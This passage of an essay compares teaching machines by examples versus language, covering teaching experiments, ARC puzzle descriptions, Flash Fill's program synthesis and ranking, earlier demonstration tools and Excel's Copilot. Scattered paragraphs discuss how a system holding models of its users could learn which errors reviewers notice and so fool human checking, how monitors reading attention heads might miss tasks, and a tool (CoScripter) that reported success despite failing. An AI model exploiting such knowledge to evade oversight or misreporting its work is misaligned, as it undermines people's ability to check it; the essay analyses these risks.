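The comparison favours language in one respect, because a replay left time for only a handful of the 20 objects, while a teacher could have typed the value of every one. Most teachers also did little to design their demonstrations. Three-quarters of the replays earned the highest possible score, so these teachers were more like a spreadsheet user filling in the top rows than someone choosing corners in the rectangle game. But a spreadsheet user types the right output for each example, whereas a replay doesn't show whether the teacher skipped an object because it was bad or because it was too far away. Input-output pairs might therefore do better than these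 demonstrations.

### When teacher and learner see different things

In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers saw which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who used language had to write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative". They wrote more, but their learners understood less. Even with the easiest rules, these pairs scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, since a teacher can collect good objects without knowing what they have in common.

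Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, found the same pattern in an earlier version of the game, where values ranged from −10 to 10 and the highest possible total was 186. The table gives the average scores of 164 pairs.

| Teaching method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who could not see the features did not help on average.

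Words worked when teacher and learner could see the same features and had names for them. Demonstrations did not require this, but the learner had to know that the teacher was trying to score well, and had to generalise correctly. Someone who sees a teacher collect a pink circle could come to prefer pink things, circles or only pink circles. In the 2020 game, learners who watched demonstrations tended to prefer circles of any colour, while only those whose teachers described the features gave pink circles their proper weight. A learner who generalised from an object's position on the screen would have done even worse.

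The advantage of language on harder tasks may not depend on human words. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar result for simulated agents that invented their own language. Demonstrations worked better on fairly easy tasks, and the invented language worked better on harder ones.

### Grid puzzles in words

*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) used more varied tasks, 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One participant, the describer, studied the pairs and wrote instructions. Another, the builder, had to follow the instructions to draw the output for a new grid, without seeing the original pairs.

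For 354 of the puzzles (88%), at least one builder drew the right grid from a description. This measure is generous because describers could read earlier successful descriptions and improve on them. On average, builders succeeded only about half the time, while describers, who had seen the examples, drew the right output about 75% of the time. Words could therefore convey most of the puzzles, but a typical description was less reliable than the examples.

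Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions. Direct commands, such as "Fill each enclosed hole with yellow", were only about as common as framing phrases and checks. Framing phrases point out what to look for in the grid. Checks, such as "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other", let builders notice that they had misread a command. Describers also relied on shared knowledge, as in "A pattern like a long A". About half of the phrases mentioned objects, and three-quarters of these gave an object's position relative to something else.

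Acquaviva and colleagues then tried the same material on a synthesizer with a DSL of 103 operations. A language model used the description to estimate which operations the program would need. When the synthesizer also had the examples, it discarded every program that failed to reproduce them. It could submit three programs per puzzle.

| What the synthesizer received | Puzzles solved, out of 183 |
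|---|---|
| Examples | 18 |
| Descriptions | 1 |
| Examples and descriptions | 16 |
| Examples and descriptions, after extra training on artificial descriptions | 22 |

People had solved all 183 of these puzzles from words alone, so poor descriptions don't explain why the synthesizer succeeded only once. It treated each description as a paraphrase of a program, but framing and checks don't paraphrase a program. Examples were easier for it to use because it could run a candidate program on them and compare the grids, while it had no similar way to test a program against a sentence.

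Descriptions can still shorten the search by identifying the relevant operations. Narrowing 103 operations to ten would cut the number of possible five-operation sequences from about 11.6 billion to 100,000, a reduction of about 17 bits.

In a later test, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 109 of the 354 puzzles when given examples, words or both, and did best with both. In one puzzle, the phrase "drilling a hole" was ambiguous, and the examples made its meaning clear. In another, GPT-4 could tell from the examples that the output used red, yellow and blue, but needed the words to learn that the colours ranked the shapes by size.

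### How many examples a sentence is worth

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured the value of a description for tasks simple enough that the best possible answer can be calculated. They treat a description as a prior and define its value as the number of extra examples a predictor would need, without the description, to make equally accurate predictions. These results don't show how much a description is worth in general, since that depends on the task and on who reads it.

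Each of their 200 tasks had a hidden mean. The examples were numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60, and a language model had to predict the next number. The description was one sentence, for instance that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. If $m$ is the mean in the description, $\tau$ its standard deviation, and $\bar{y}$ the average of $n$ examples, the best prediction is

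$$\frac{cm + n\bar{y}}{c+n}, \qquad c = \frac{60^2}{\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau = 30$, $c$ is 4, so the sentence counts as much as four examples. If two examples average 450, the best prediction is $(4 \times 510 + 2 \times 450)/6 = 490$. With $\tau = 10$, the sentence counts as much as 36 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues compared six language models with an ideal predictor that used this formula. The most precise descriptions helped the ideal predictor as much as 34.6 examples would. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, each gained less than a third as much. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had typical errors within 0.3 of the ideal predictor's, which was about 9.4. These four were not just copying an accurate mean from the prompt. When the prompts kept the same means but gave a standard deviation of 30, the benefit for three of them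 fell to between 11 and 14 examples, close to the ideal predictor's 13.7.

A description may also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues made one description in ten irrelevant to its task and stated this risk in the prompt. The benefit of a description to the ideal predictor fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0. Nearly all of the remaining benefit came from using the examples to judge whether the description was right, since a predictor that never revised its trust in the description gained only 0.3 examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor here too.

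They also prove a limit for a related task, in which the learner must find $d$ unknown weights. Suppose the description is relevant with probability $p$, and each weight has variance $V$ before the learner reads anything. Without examples, the learner can only multiply the description's values by $p$, which leaves an error of at least $(1-p^2)dV$, however precise the description is. If $V$ is large and $t < d$, $t$ examples without a description leave an error of about $(d-t)V$. The two errors are equal when $t = p^2d$, so the description can't be worth more than about $p^2d$ examples.

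In their illustration with five weights, a very precise description is worth about 106 examples if it is certainly relevant, but only 4.7 if it has a 10% chance of being irrelevant. (The formula gives 4.05, but $V$ is only 10 here.) Once the learner has seen 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5, because the learner can use those examples to judge whether the description is relevant. A user who adds a few examples to a description therefore lets the machine catch bad wording.

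These are artificial number tasks, and ordinary instructions don't come with a standard deviation or a probability of being wrong. The experiment still shows that how much a language model gains from words depends heavily on how it processes them.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by examples or by instructions, and looked for differences inside the models. They studied attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of a text. For each method, they identified the 20 heads that did the most to make the model perform the tasks. In the four main models, only four to seven of the 20 were the same for both methods. A monitor that reads the task from the heads involved in following instructions might therefore miss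 a task given by example.

Davidson and colleagues also report that models could learn from examples after training only to predict text, but generally needed further training, some of it on human preferences, to follow instructions. This somewhat supports the hope that examples require less knowledge of people. But a language model keeps what it learned about people from their writing even when the prompt contains only examples. It can continue "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" because it has already learned what capitals are.

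### Less about the task, or less about people

In the game, demonstrations conveyed less about complicated rules than language did. The rules concerned only colour, shape and fill, so this result doesn't show whether demonstrations also convey less about people. A sentence can convey a lot about a task and almost nothing about its author. The most precise descriptions in Nguyen and colleagues' prompts, for instance, were worth dozens of examples but contained only the parameters of a distribution.

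The ARC descriptions probably contain information about people. Describers added checks where they expected a builder to go wrong, so a large collection would show which steps people tend to misread. A system could use that knowledge to fool a reviewer. But near misses like "1234: no" also show which wrong rules a teacher expects a learner to consider.

None of these studies measured how much a learner could infer about the author from examples or from words. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) comes closest, since it tests how well a system can predict a person's preferences. When a language model made the predictions, answers to open-ended questions were far more useful than choices between two options. But a different method that tracked uncertainty about the person did better still using the choices. The people in that study were answering questions about their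 preferences, whereas a spreadsheet user would reveal theirs only incidentally. Experimenters could test this directly by giving one group of readers a user's examples and another group the same user's description of the task, then seeing which group better predicts the results the user would approve of or the rows the user would check.

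## How Flash Fill turns examples into programs, and what its designers put in

Flash Fill is a good case for studying what information about people a synthesizer contains, because its designers published its language, search method and ranking. Anything the system contains about users, apart from what a user's examples reveal, was there before that user opened the spreadsheet.

Researchers had been building programs from examples for decades before Flash Fill. In 1977 Phillip Summers showed how to derive small Lisp programs from a few input-output pairs, and in 1983 Ehud Shapiro described a system that inferred logic programs from facts supplied by a user. In the 1990s many researchers worked on programming by demonstration, in which the system records each step as the user carries out the task. The Microsoft researcher Sumit Gulwani (2011) described a system that needed only the input and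 the finished output in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. This is less work for the user but leaves the system with more to infer. His prototype was an add-in for Excel 2010, and Flash Fill became part of Excel 2013.

### The language

A program in Gulwani's language builds its output in pieces, from left to right. Each piece is constant text, a substring of the input, or the result of a loop. The program finds where a substring starts and ends by counting characters or by describing the text on either side of a position with tokens, which stand for kinds of text such as a run of digits or a hyphen. In one task from an Excel help forum, a user wanted the quantities from product names such as "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ" and "CHORE BOY HD SC SPNG 1 PK". A program can extract them by copying everything from the first number to the end, even though no single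 pattern in the language describes all the quantities.

A loop can copy each capital letter in a string, which turns "International Business Machines" into "IBM". A program can also treat rows differently depending on what they contain. One task was to put phone numbers in a uniform format and add the area code 425 where it was missing. The program checks whether the row contains at least three groups of digits. If so, as in "510.220.5586", it joins them with hyphens. Otherwise it writes "425-" in front of the two groups it finds.

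Gulwani kept the patterns simple. They can't contain an "or", for instance, because the synthesizer then couldn't list the matching patterns efficiently. Some of the language's limits therefore come from what a computer can search quickly rather than from anything about users.

### Millions of programs in one graph

An Excel user wanted to add a title before each name in a column and gave one example, the input "Roger" with the output "Mr. Roger". Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, report that Flash Fill finds more than a thousand ways to get just the "r" of "Mr." from the input, more than ten thousand ways to copy "Roger", and more than ten million programs in all.

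Flash Fill keeps all of these until another example rules them out. Computer scientists use the term "version space" for the set of hypotheses that fit the examples so far. This one is too large to list, so Gulwani represents it as a graph. The graph has a point for each position in the output, including the start and the end, and a line from each point to every later point. Each line represents the piece of output between its two points and is labeled with every way of producing that piece. A route from start to end divides the output into pieces, and picking one way to produce each piece gives a program.

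The output "425-706-7709" has 12 characters. There are 2,048 ways to divide it into pieces, but the graph needs only 78 lines. The labels are compact too, because the start and end of a substring are independent. If there are a hundred ways to find each, the label stores 200 descriptions instead of 10,000 pairs. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes a later extension of the system, in which the stored structure contained about 600 symbols on average and typically represented $10^{20}$ expressions.

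When the user gives a second example, the synthesizer builds a graph for it and intersects the two graphs. It keeps only the options that produce the right piece of output in both examples. On more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, the 2011 prototype took less than a tenth of a second on average.

### Counting the programs by hand

Gulwani's full language allows too many programs to count by hand, but a toy version works the same way. Its programs can only insert constant text, copy the *n*th character or *n*th capital letter from either end, and use a loop to copy every capital letter in order. The user types "GF" beside "Gordon Freeman" and then "AV" beside "Alyx Vance".

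| Piece of output | Options after "Gordon Freeman" | Options after "Alyx Vance" as well |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | constant "G"; 1st character; 14th character from the end; 1st capital; 2nd capital from the end | 1st character; 1st capital; 2nd capital from the end |
| Second letter | constant "F"; 8th character; 7th character from the end; 2nd capital; last capital | 2nd capital; last capital |
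| Both letters together | constant "GF"; every capital in order | every capital in order |

To count the programs, let $N_j$ be the number of ways to write the output up to point $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the number of options on the line from point $i$ to point $j$. Then

$$N_0 = 1, \qquad N_j = \sum_{i<j} N_i\, w_{ij}.$$

After one example, $N_1$ is 5 and $N_2$ is $5 \times 5 + 1 \times 2 = 27$, so 27 programs fit. The second example rules out all the constants. Because the names differ in length, it also rules out every option that counts characters except "1st character". That leaves $3 \times 2 + 1 = 7$ programs.

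All seven print "JS" for "John Smith". For "Mary Jane Watson", they print five different outputs: "MJ", "MW", "JJ", "JW" and "MJW". When outputs differed like this, Gulwani's prototype filled the cell with the highest-ranked one and highlighted it, and the user could right-click to choose another.

### Rows that need different programs

Sometimes no program without conditions fits all the examples. In that case, the synthesizer starts with each example in its own group and merges two groups if at least one program fits both. It favours merges that leave other merges possible, to keep the number of groups small. Then, for each group, it searches for a condition on the input that separates that group from the rest.

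The condition may have nothing to do with the user's reason for treating the rows differently. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, wanted to add up the visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". In his examples, the output was the number of visits for those pages and 0 for all others. The language had no token for the word "pictures", but the synthesizer found a program that checks whether the address contains at least six slashes. On Zorn's list, only the picture pages met this condition, so the results were right. The program would have left out a page stored directly in the folder, because its address would have had only five slashes.

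Grouping can also catch typing errors. One user turned "Otis Daniels" into "Otis, D." and "Mary Leslie" into "Mary, L.", but typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. The synthesizer could not group this example with the others or find a condition that separated it from them, so it treated the example as a likely mistake and suggested "Kimberly, J." Gulwani gets around Kripke's problem about mistakes in practice by assuming that a user is more likely to mistype one cell than to want a special rule for it. This assumption about people is very modest, but it could not have come from the three examples.

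### What the designers took from users

Gulwani began by studying how people asked for help in spreadsheet forums. They mostly described what they wanted by giving examples, and getting a working program often took several exchanges over a few days. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from untidy lines of text. An expert's first program copied the 12 characters after a square bracket, and the second looked for the first hyphen. Each failed on a line that the user had not yet posted. The third program looked for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and it worked.

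Gulwani designed the synthesizer to replace that expert, and chose operations that could express the tasks in the forums. Gulwani and colleagues recommend that designers follow the same procedure for other kinds of task, by finding out what people struggle with and can show by example, then writing a language that covers many of those tasks but is small enough to search. Flash Fill's hypothesis space therefore reflects what Excel users have wanted in the past, much like Goodman's record of which predicates people have projected.

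The tokens come from human writing and include digits, capital letters, accented letters and punctuation marks, along with the start and end of the text. These tokens were not enough for tasks that depend on what the text means, such as finding the day of the week for a date. Most of the tasks that the 2011 language could not express were of this kind.

Gulwani and colleagues let programs look up values in tables. For dates, they supplied one table with the names of the 12 months and another with the endings "st", "nd", "rd" and "th" for the numbers 1 to 31. A program can then turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008" by looking up month 6, copying the first three letters of its name and looking up the ending for 3. Without a table of months, the synthesizer would need an example for each month. The extended system learned more than 50 test tasks from at most three examples each, and 70% of them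 from one. The two date tables contain facts about the calendar and the English language, but nothing about any particular user's behavior.

The ranking contains more direct assumptions about users. Gulwani justified it by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right, and some of his rules do favor simplicity, such as ranking programs with fewer pieces higher. In the toy language, this puts the loop above the six programs that write the letters separately, so "Mary Jane Watson" becomes "MJW". Other rules depend on what users tend to want. Positions at the start or end of the text rank high because such extractions are more common. Copying a substring from the input ranks above writing constant text, because text that the user wants in every row is unlikely to also appear in the input. Gulwani acknowledged that some of these choices were subjective, but said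 they worked well.

### From "Mr Feynman" to "Ms Wolfram"

Ranking substrings above constants usually helps. If a user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the "M" should come from the name. But this preference can go wrong when a letter meant as constant text also occurs in the input.

*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes such a failure in FlashMeta, a 2015 system similar to Flash Fill. Given the example "Richard Feynman" with the output "Mr Feynman", FlashMeta produced a program that turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". The system penalised constant text, so its program took the "r" of "Mr" from "Richard" by copying the first letter in lower case. For "Stephen", that letter is "s". Building in the fact that "Mr" is a title would have prevented the error.

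Singh and Gulwani addressed the same problem in Flash Fill, using the "Mr. Roger" example, and replaced the hand-written ranking with a learned one. They took 175 tasks, with five examples each, from the Excel team and help forums. For training, they counted a program as correct if it fitted all the examples for its task, and as incorrect if it fitted only some. They then adjusted the weights of 33 features so that at least one correct program scored higher than every incorrect one. In "Mr. Roger", the "r" is a single letter between two pieces of constant text, "M" and ".", so features for length and neighbouring pieces can favour treating it as constant too.

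In one test, Singh and Gulwani trained the ranking on 30% of the tasks and tried it on the other 123. The learned ranking needed only one example for 91 of them, while the hand-written ranking always needed more than one. Over ten such tests, the learned ranking needed 1.49 examples on average and the hand-written one 4.17. Ellis and Gulwani (2017) report in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

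Learning the ranking from data doesn't always prevent the error. Ellis and Gulwani gave the example "Rebecca" with the output "Dr. Rebecca" to PROSE, Microsoft's later library for building synthesizers. PROSE turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". They then trained a ranking on which operations a program contains, and the result was the same.

They fixed it by looking at what a program does when it runs. The faulty program reads the "R" of "Rebecca" twice, once for the title and once for the name. Users seldom want a program to copy overlapping parts of the input, so penalizing this was enough to correct the case.

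Ellis and Gulwani also had the system compare a program's outputs across the whole column. The system summarises the outputs as patterns, using about 30 tokens that include names and English words, and ranks programs higher when their outputs look alike. Suppose a user adds a missing bracket to turn "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". The simplest program adds a bracket to every row, which turns "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]". With the new ranking, the system instead chose a more complicated program that adds a bracket only where one is missing.

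They tested several rankings on 447 string tasks and counted a task as solved only if every output was right.

| Ranking | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| PROSE's hand-written ranking | 76.4% |
| Learned from program structure | 57.9% |
| Learned from outputs | 66.5% |
| Learned from structure, outputs and how the program runs | 83.5% |

The hand-written ranking had an advantage because engineers had tuned it on these same tasks, while the learned rankings were tested on tasks that were not in their training data. The combined ranking still did better. The appearance of a program's outputs was also a better guide to what users wanted than the program's structure.

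### Is the ranking a human model?

Flash Fill's users give it no instructions in words, but its designers had already built in a good deal of information about users. Singh and Gulwani fitted their ranking to outputs that people had asked for, so it even counts as a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition.

This prior would be of little use for fooling an overseer, though. It contains general tendencies, for example that single letters between constants are usually constant, but nothing about which rows a user will check. It is the same for every user, and the system uses it only to choose a program. An engineer could also inspect all 33 weights on one page, which is impossible for a prior taken from a language model.

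The preference for uniform outputs is more worrying. Someone checking a column will notice "Do. Oliver" or a doubled bracket because it looks odd. A ranking that avoids odd-looking outputs prevents many such mistakes, but those that remain will tend to look normal. The manager wanted an "X" for each vacant post, but a program that prints an initial in every row gives a more uniform column, and the manager might not notice the error at a glance. This is a small version of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about the transit system. Ellis and Gulwani didn't measure how easily people could spot the remaining errors, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice, and the higher accuracy may well be worth it.

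A ranking that adapted to each user would be a bigger step towards the kind of model that Kumar and Garrabrant fear. Gulwani mentioned the "fascinating prospect" of personalising the ranking according to the user's last few tasks. A ranking that recorded only which programs the user wanted would still be fairly harmless, but one that also learned from the user's corrections would gradually collect information about which errors that user notices.

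If a program is readable, users can check it without relying on how its outputs look. In *FlashFill++*, Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues (2023) present a successor to Flash Fill that can write its programs as readable code in Excel's formula language, Python or PowerFx, another Microsoft formula language. They say several products with millions of users each are adopting it. Like the original, it relies on a DSL its designers wrote for the purpose. If Zorn had seen his program as a formula, he could have found the test for six slashes and realised it had nothing to do with pictures. But this helps only people who can read formulas, and Gulwani designed the original system for people who have trouble writing them.

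## What the use of example-driven tools shows

The study behind Flash Fill is better evidence than the teaching experiments of whether people naturally use examples to describe tasks. People in the experiments gave examples because an experimenter asked them to, while the study looked at posts in spreadsheet help forums, where novices chose how to describe their tasks. Gulwani and colleagues report that "most specifications consisted solely of one or more input–output examples." They call the study extensive, but they don't give the number of posts they read or the share that contained only examples.

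People who posted examples on the spreadsheet forums were writing for a human expert, whose role Flash Fill took over. The expert had some idea of what spreadsheet users want and could ask questions, as some later synthesizers do. The forums therefore show that people readily give examples to someone who can work out what they mean, but they are weaker evidence that examples are enough for a machine that knows nothing about people.

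Gulwani and colleagues also picked tasks that users could clearly show by example, so Flash Fill's success is weak evidence about other tasks. Even in a spreadsheet, some tasks are easy to put into words. According to Gantenbein, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, an article from Microsoft's news centre, the project began on a flight in December 2009, when the businesswoman in the next seat asked Gulwani how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names. She explained the task in one sentence, without an example.

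### Why earlier systems failed to catch on

Many systems before Flash Fill learned from recorded demonstrations. *Low-Code Programming Models* (2022), a review, calls a demonstration "an elaborate example". Generalising from a demonstration causes similar problems. The program may not do what the user intended, or may keep running in circumstances the user never foresaw.

In *Why PBD Systems Fail* ("PBD" is programming by demonstration), Lau (2008) tried to explain why none of this technology had become widely used. Lau, a researcher at IBM, had worked on three such systems. SMARTedit was a text editor that learned repetitive edits from one or two demonstrations. Sheepdog learned from recordings of experts how to repair Windows settings. CoScripter recorded web tasks as scripts that people could share. Lau drew on user studies and informal feedback but gave no counts, so we can't tell which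 problems were the most common.

Some of the problems were with correcting mistakes. SMARTedit, like Flash Fill, kept a version space. If a user made one mistake in an example, or wanted something the system couldn't express, no program was left in that space and the user had to start again. Gulwani's prototype handled typing mistakes better, by setting apart the example that didn't fit. To correct Sheepdog, users had to record another demonstration and retrain it. SMARTedit's users complained that they couldn't change the learned program directly, for instance by setting the font size to 12.

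Users also had trouble trusting a program they couldn't read. They could find out what a Sheepdog procedure would do only by running it, and system administrators worried that one they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau argues that 99% accuracy isn't good enough if the other 1% could be destructive. McDaniel, in a chapter on programming by demonstration, calls the machine learning in such systems "temperamental, unreliable, and, to the untrained user, mysterious". McDaniel's remedy was to let users point out the data that mattered at key moments, which gives the system a hint that the examples lack without requiring words.

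CoScripter's failures were harder to notice. One misread step usually made the rest of the script go wrong, yet the system still reported that it had finished successfully. Lau found that few users watched closely enough to catch this. Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep models of humans out of AI systems, partly to protect the value of human checking. But in everyday use, people may check poorly even when the system has no information that would help it fool them.

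The last problem was the time and effort these tools required. A user has to start the system, teach it and supervise it, and many people thought it faster to do a quick edit by hand. SMARTedit was at first a separate text editor, so people also had to leave their usual editor to use it. Several CoScripter users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the task.

Lau's solution included describing programs in words. CoScripter wrote each script as a list of plain-text steps, which users could read and edit. SMARTedit displayed instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", meaning bold, but its users would have preferred descriptions like "delete all hyperlinks". They had specified their tasks without language but wanted to check the result in words. Engineers can write fixed templates that turn simple programs into sentences using very little information about the reader.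 But Lau regarded good high-level summaries as a challenge for learning algorithms. An algorithm that learned which summaries satisfy people would have a more worrying kind of human model.

In the opinion piece *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same line of work. He writes that the developers of Sheepdog, CoScripter and several other systems responded to early confusion by adding feedback and improving explanations, which made the systems much easier to use. He also thinks critics overrate predictability, since nobody can predict exactly where Microsoft Word will place a picture. He has a point about pictures, because users can see at once when one is misplaced, but a wrong initial in row 412 of a spreadsheet is much easier to miss.

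### How Flash Fill reached users

Gulwani first presented the idea to managers of the Office 2013 project in early 2010, without a demonstration. According to Gantenbein, they interrupted to say they already believed it would be useful but didn't believe he could build it, because it looked "too much like magic". He spent the next three weeks writing a version to show them. Chad Rothschiller, a program manager on the Excel team, recalls that the early demonstrations needed several clicks and a lot of setup.

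Flash Fill, which Microsoft released in January 2013, starts by itself once the user has begun a repetitive task. It suggests the remaining entries in grey, and the user can accept them all with one click. This removes most of the obstacles that Lau described, since users stay in a program they already know and usually type only a few cells. Mistakes are also less dangerous than in Sheepdog, where they could wipe a hard disk. But a user can still accept five hundred rows without having looked at them all.

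Microsoft says it also used the same research in a PowerShell command that extracts data from text, an import wizard for databases, and the file import in Power Query, a tool for preparing data. Column From Examples, a similar feature in Microsoft's data tools, did not at first use PROSE, the library that grew out of Flash Fill. When a user, Kawabata, asked about this on a Microsoft forum, the product group replied that it was not using PROSE "at the moment". At least one other team at Microsoft therefore thought it worth supporting examples with different code. According to *PowerShell module for the Microsoft Program Synthesis SDK*, nobody carried the PowerShell command over to PowerShell Core, the later cross-platform version.

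Two accounts from outside Microsoft give some idea of how Column From Examples behaves. The Data School's *Column From Examples in Power Query* describes a user who wanted to label products by size, so that "Men's Bib Shorts M" became "Medium". Three examples were enough. There were three sizes, so this is the minimum for a system that has no built-in meanings for S, M and L. *Formula by Example*, from ICAEW, the English and Welsh institute of chartered accountants, reports a stranger result. The tool had trouble producing plain initials but managed once each example included full stops. A user who wanted "GF" could therefore get further by asking for "G.F." and deleting the full stops. Few people would guess this workaround, which is unrelated to how they would teach a colleague.

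### What the usage claims leave out

Most public information about Flash Fill's success comes from Microsoft. According to a conference biography of Gulwani (2017), "hundreds of millions of people" use the feature. Microsoft's *Can AI Generate Programs to Help Automate Busy Work?*, written five years after the release, claims that Flash Fill has saved users "millions of tedious hours". Neither source explains how its figure was calculated, and the two are somewhat hard to reconcile. If 200 million people saved 10 million hours, each saved an average of three minutes over five years. Either most of these people hardly use the feature or at least one of the claims is imprecise.

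Microsoft's page about Flash Fill includes quotes from more than twenty enthusiastic reviews and blog posts but no error rate. According to Gantenbein, the developers' goal was for one example to be enough in most cases and for users almost never to need more than two or three. Singh and Gulwani tested the ranking but did not measure what happens when ordinary users decide for themselves that a column looks right.

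The most useful figure would be how often people accept a wrong fill, but published data are scarce and it would be hard to measure. Excel could count accepted suggestions, but that count would include mistakes nobody noticed, and only mistakes that users corrected would be recorded as errors. If engineers then adjusted the ranking to increase acceptances, they would partly be favouring programs whose mistakes people overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this pressure between versions. Singh and Gulwani avoided it by training their ranking on tasks with known correct outputs.

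In 2013, Excel users who didn't want to give Flash Fill examples had to write a formula or a macro, or do the work by hand. They couldn't describe the task in a sentence and have Excel do it, so Flash Fill's popularity doesn't show that examples work better than words.

### Typed instructions in Excel

Excel users can now describe a task in words with the COPILOT function, which sends a typed instruction to a language model, along with any cells the user selects. *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft's help page for the feature, lists the instruction as required and the cells as optional. With Flash Fill, the user types examples and no instruction. The two methods can overlap, because a COPILOT user can select cells that contain finished examples.

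Microsoft recommends the COPILOT function for summarising, classifying and generating text, and tells users to use ordinary formulas when they need accuracy or reproducibility. It also warns that the same formula may give different results over time because the company will update the model. Flash Fill finds one program and runs it on every row, so checking a few ordinary names gives a user good reason to trust the result for similar names. The COPILOT function returns a language model's answers rather than a program, so the same check may reveal less about the remaining rows.

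When a task depends on meaning, words have a clear advantage, or at least a model that has learned from them does. Copilot, the assistant built into Excel, also has an "Agent mode" that follows typed requests. ICAEW reports that it can correct "Frnce" in a column of countries and translate a column into another language. A synthesizer without knowledge of countries would need an example or a table entry for each misspelling, much as Flash Fill's extended version needed a table of months.

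A written instruction can produce an answer even when the data is missing. Office Watch's *Excel's Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* reports a test in which the instruction "sum the numbers above" returned 15, and adding the word "all" returned a very different answer. The function can access only the cells a user includes in the formula, and this formula included none, so the model had no numbers to add, however well it understood the instruction. A synthesizer could not have run without inputs.

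Microsoft has kept example-driven features in Excel alongside typed instructions. Flash Fill is still on by default in Excel for Windows, according to Microsoft's current help. Microsoft's *Save time with Flash Fill* advises users of the web version to "type a few examples to show a clear pattern". Formula by Example, a newer feature introduced in *More on Formula by Example* (Solodkin, 2023), also learns from examples. It writes a formula that updates when the data change, while Flash Fill fills a column with fixed text. By October 2025, Microsoft offered Formula by Example in Excel for Windows to Copilot subscribers, and to others only for tables in the web version.

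The two methods also show signs of merging. Microsoft once explained the name PROSE as program synthesis using examples, but in a 2021 post about generating formulas from examples in Power Apps, a tool for building business apps, it expanded the name to "Programming by Examples and Natural Language". Much of the new work on Excel in 2026 concerns Copilot. This may be because typed instructions can handle more kinds of task, or only because Microsoft wants to sell subscriptions, but neither reason would show that words are better than examples for filling a column of initials.

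Copilot also uses far more information about people than Flash Fill did. *What is New in Excel for March 2026* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's announcement, describes a feature that automatically brings in context from emails, meetings, chats and files, so that Copilot's edits reflect the latest information about users and their work. A system with access to someone's emails could, in principle, work out which totals their manager always asks about, and so which cells they are likely to check, though there is no evidence that Copilot does this. Most of the information comes from sources other than the sentence the user types, and Copilot would still have the emails and the language model if the user gave three examples instead.

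Microsoft has also added features that address Lau's complaints about correction and trust. In May 2026, it introduced a view of the changes Copilot makes to a workbook (*What is New in Excel for May 2026*, 2026). *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026) adds that Copilot can summarise recent changes, explain how people and AI modified a workbook, and undo specific edits. Undoing an edit helps whether a person or Copilot made the mistake. The explanations are less independent, because the user relies on Copilot to describe its own work.

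## Trials of synthesizers that ask why the user chose an example

A pragmatic synthesizer, unlike a literal one, takes into account why a helpful user would have picked the examples it receives. Researchers have built several for small sets of programs, and the people who tried them usually got the right program with fewer examples. All of them knew they were teaching a machine, which matters a lot for how far the results apply.

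The method comes from Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a mathematical model of conversation that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) explains it with three cartoon faces. One is bare, one wears glasses, and one wears glasses and a hat. If someone describes a face as "glasses", the model predicts that a listener will pick the face with only glasses. The word is also true of the third face, but a speaker who meant that one would probably have said "hat".

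### From a literal synthesizer to a pragmatic one

In 2020, Pu and colleagues applied this model to programming by example in three steps. The first is a literal synthesizer, $L_0$, which gives equal probability to every program $w$ that fits the example $u$. The second is an informative speaker, $S_1$, a simulated user who prefers examples that would lead the literal synthesizer to the right program:

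$$S_1(u \mid w) = \frac{L_0(w \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} L_0(w \mid u')}.$$

The third is the pragmatic synthesizer, $L_1$, which works backwards from the example to the program that this simulated user probably had in mind:

$$L_1(w \mid u) = \frac{S_1(u \mid w)}{\sum_{w'} S_1(u \mid w')}.$$

This is essentially the model of teaching that Shafto and colleagues tested on people, stopped after one round.

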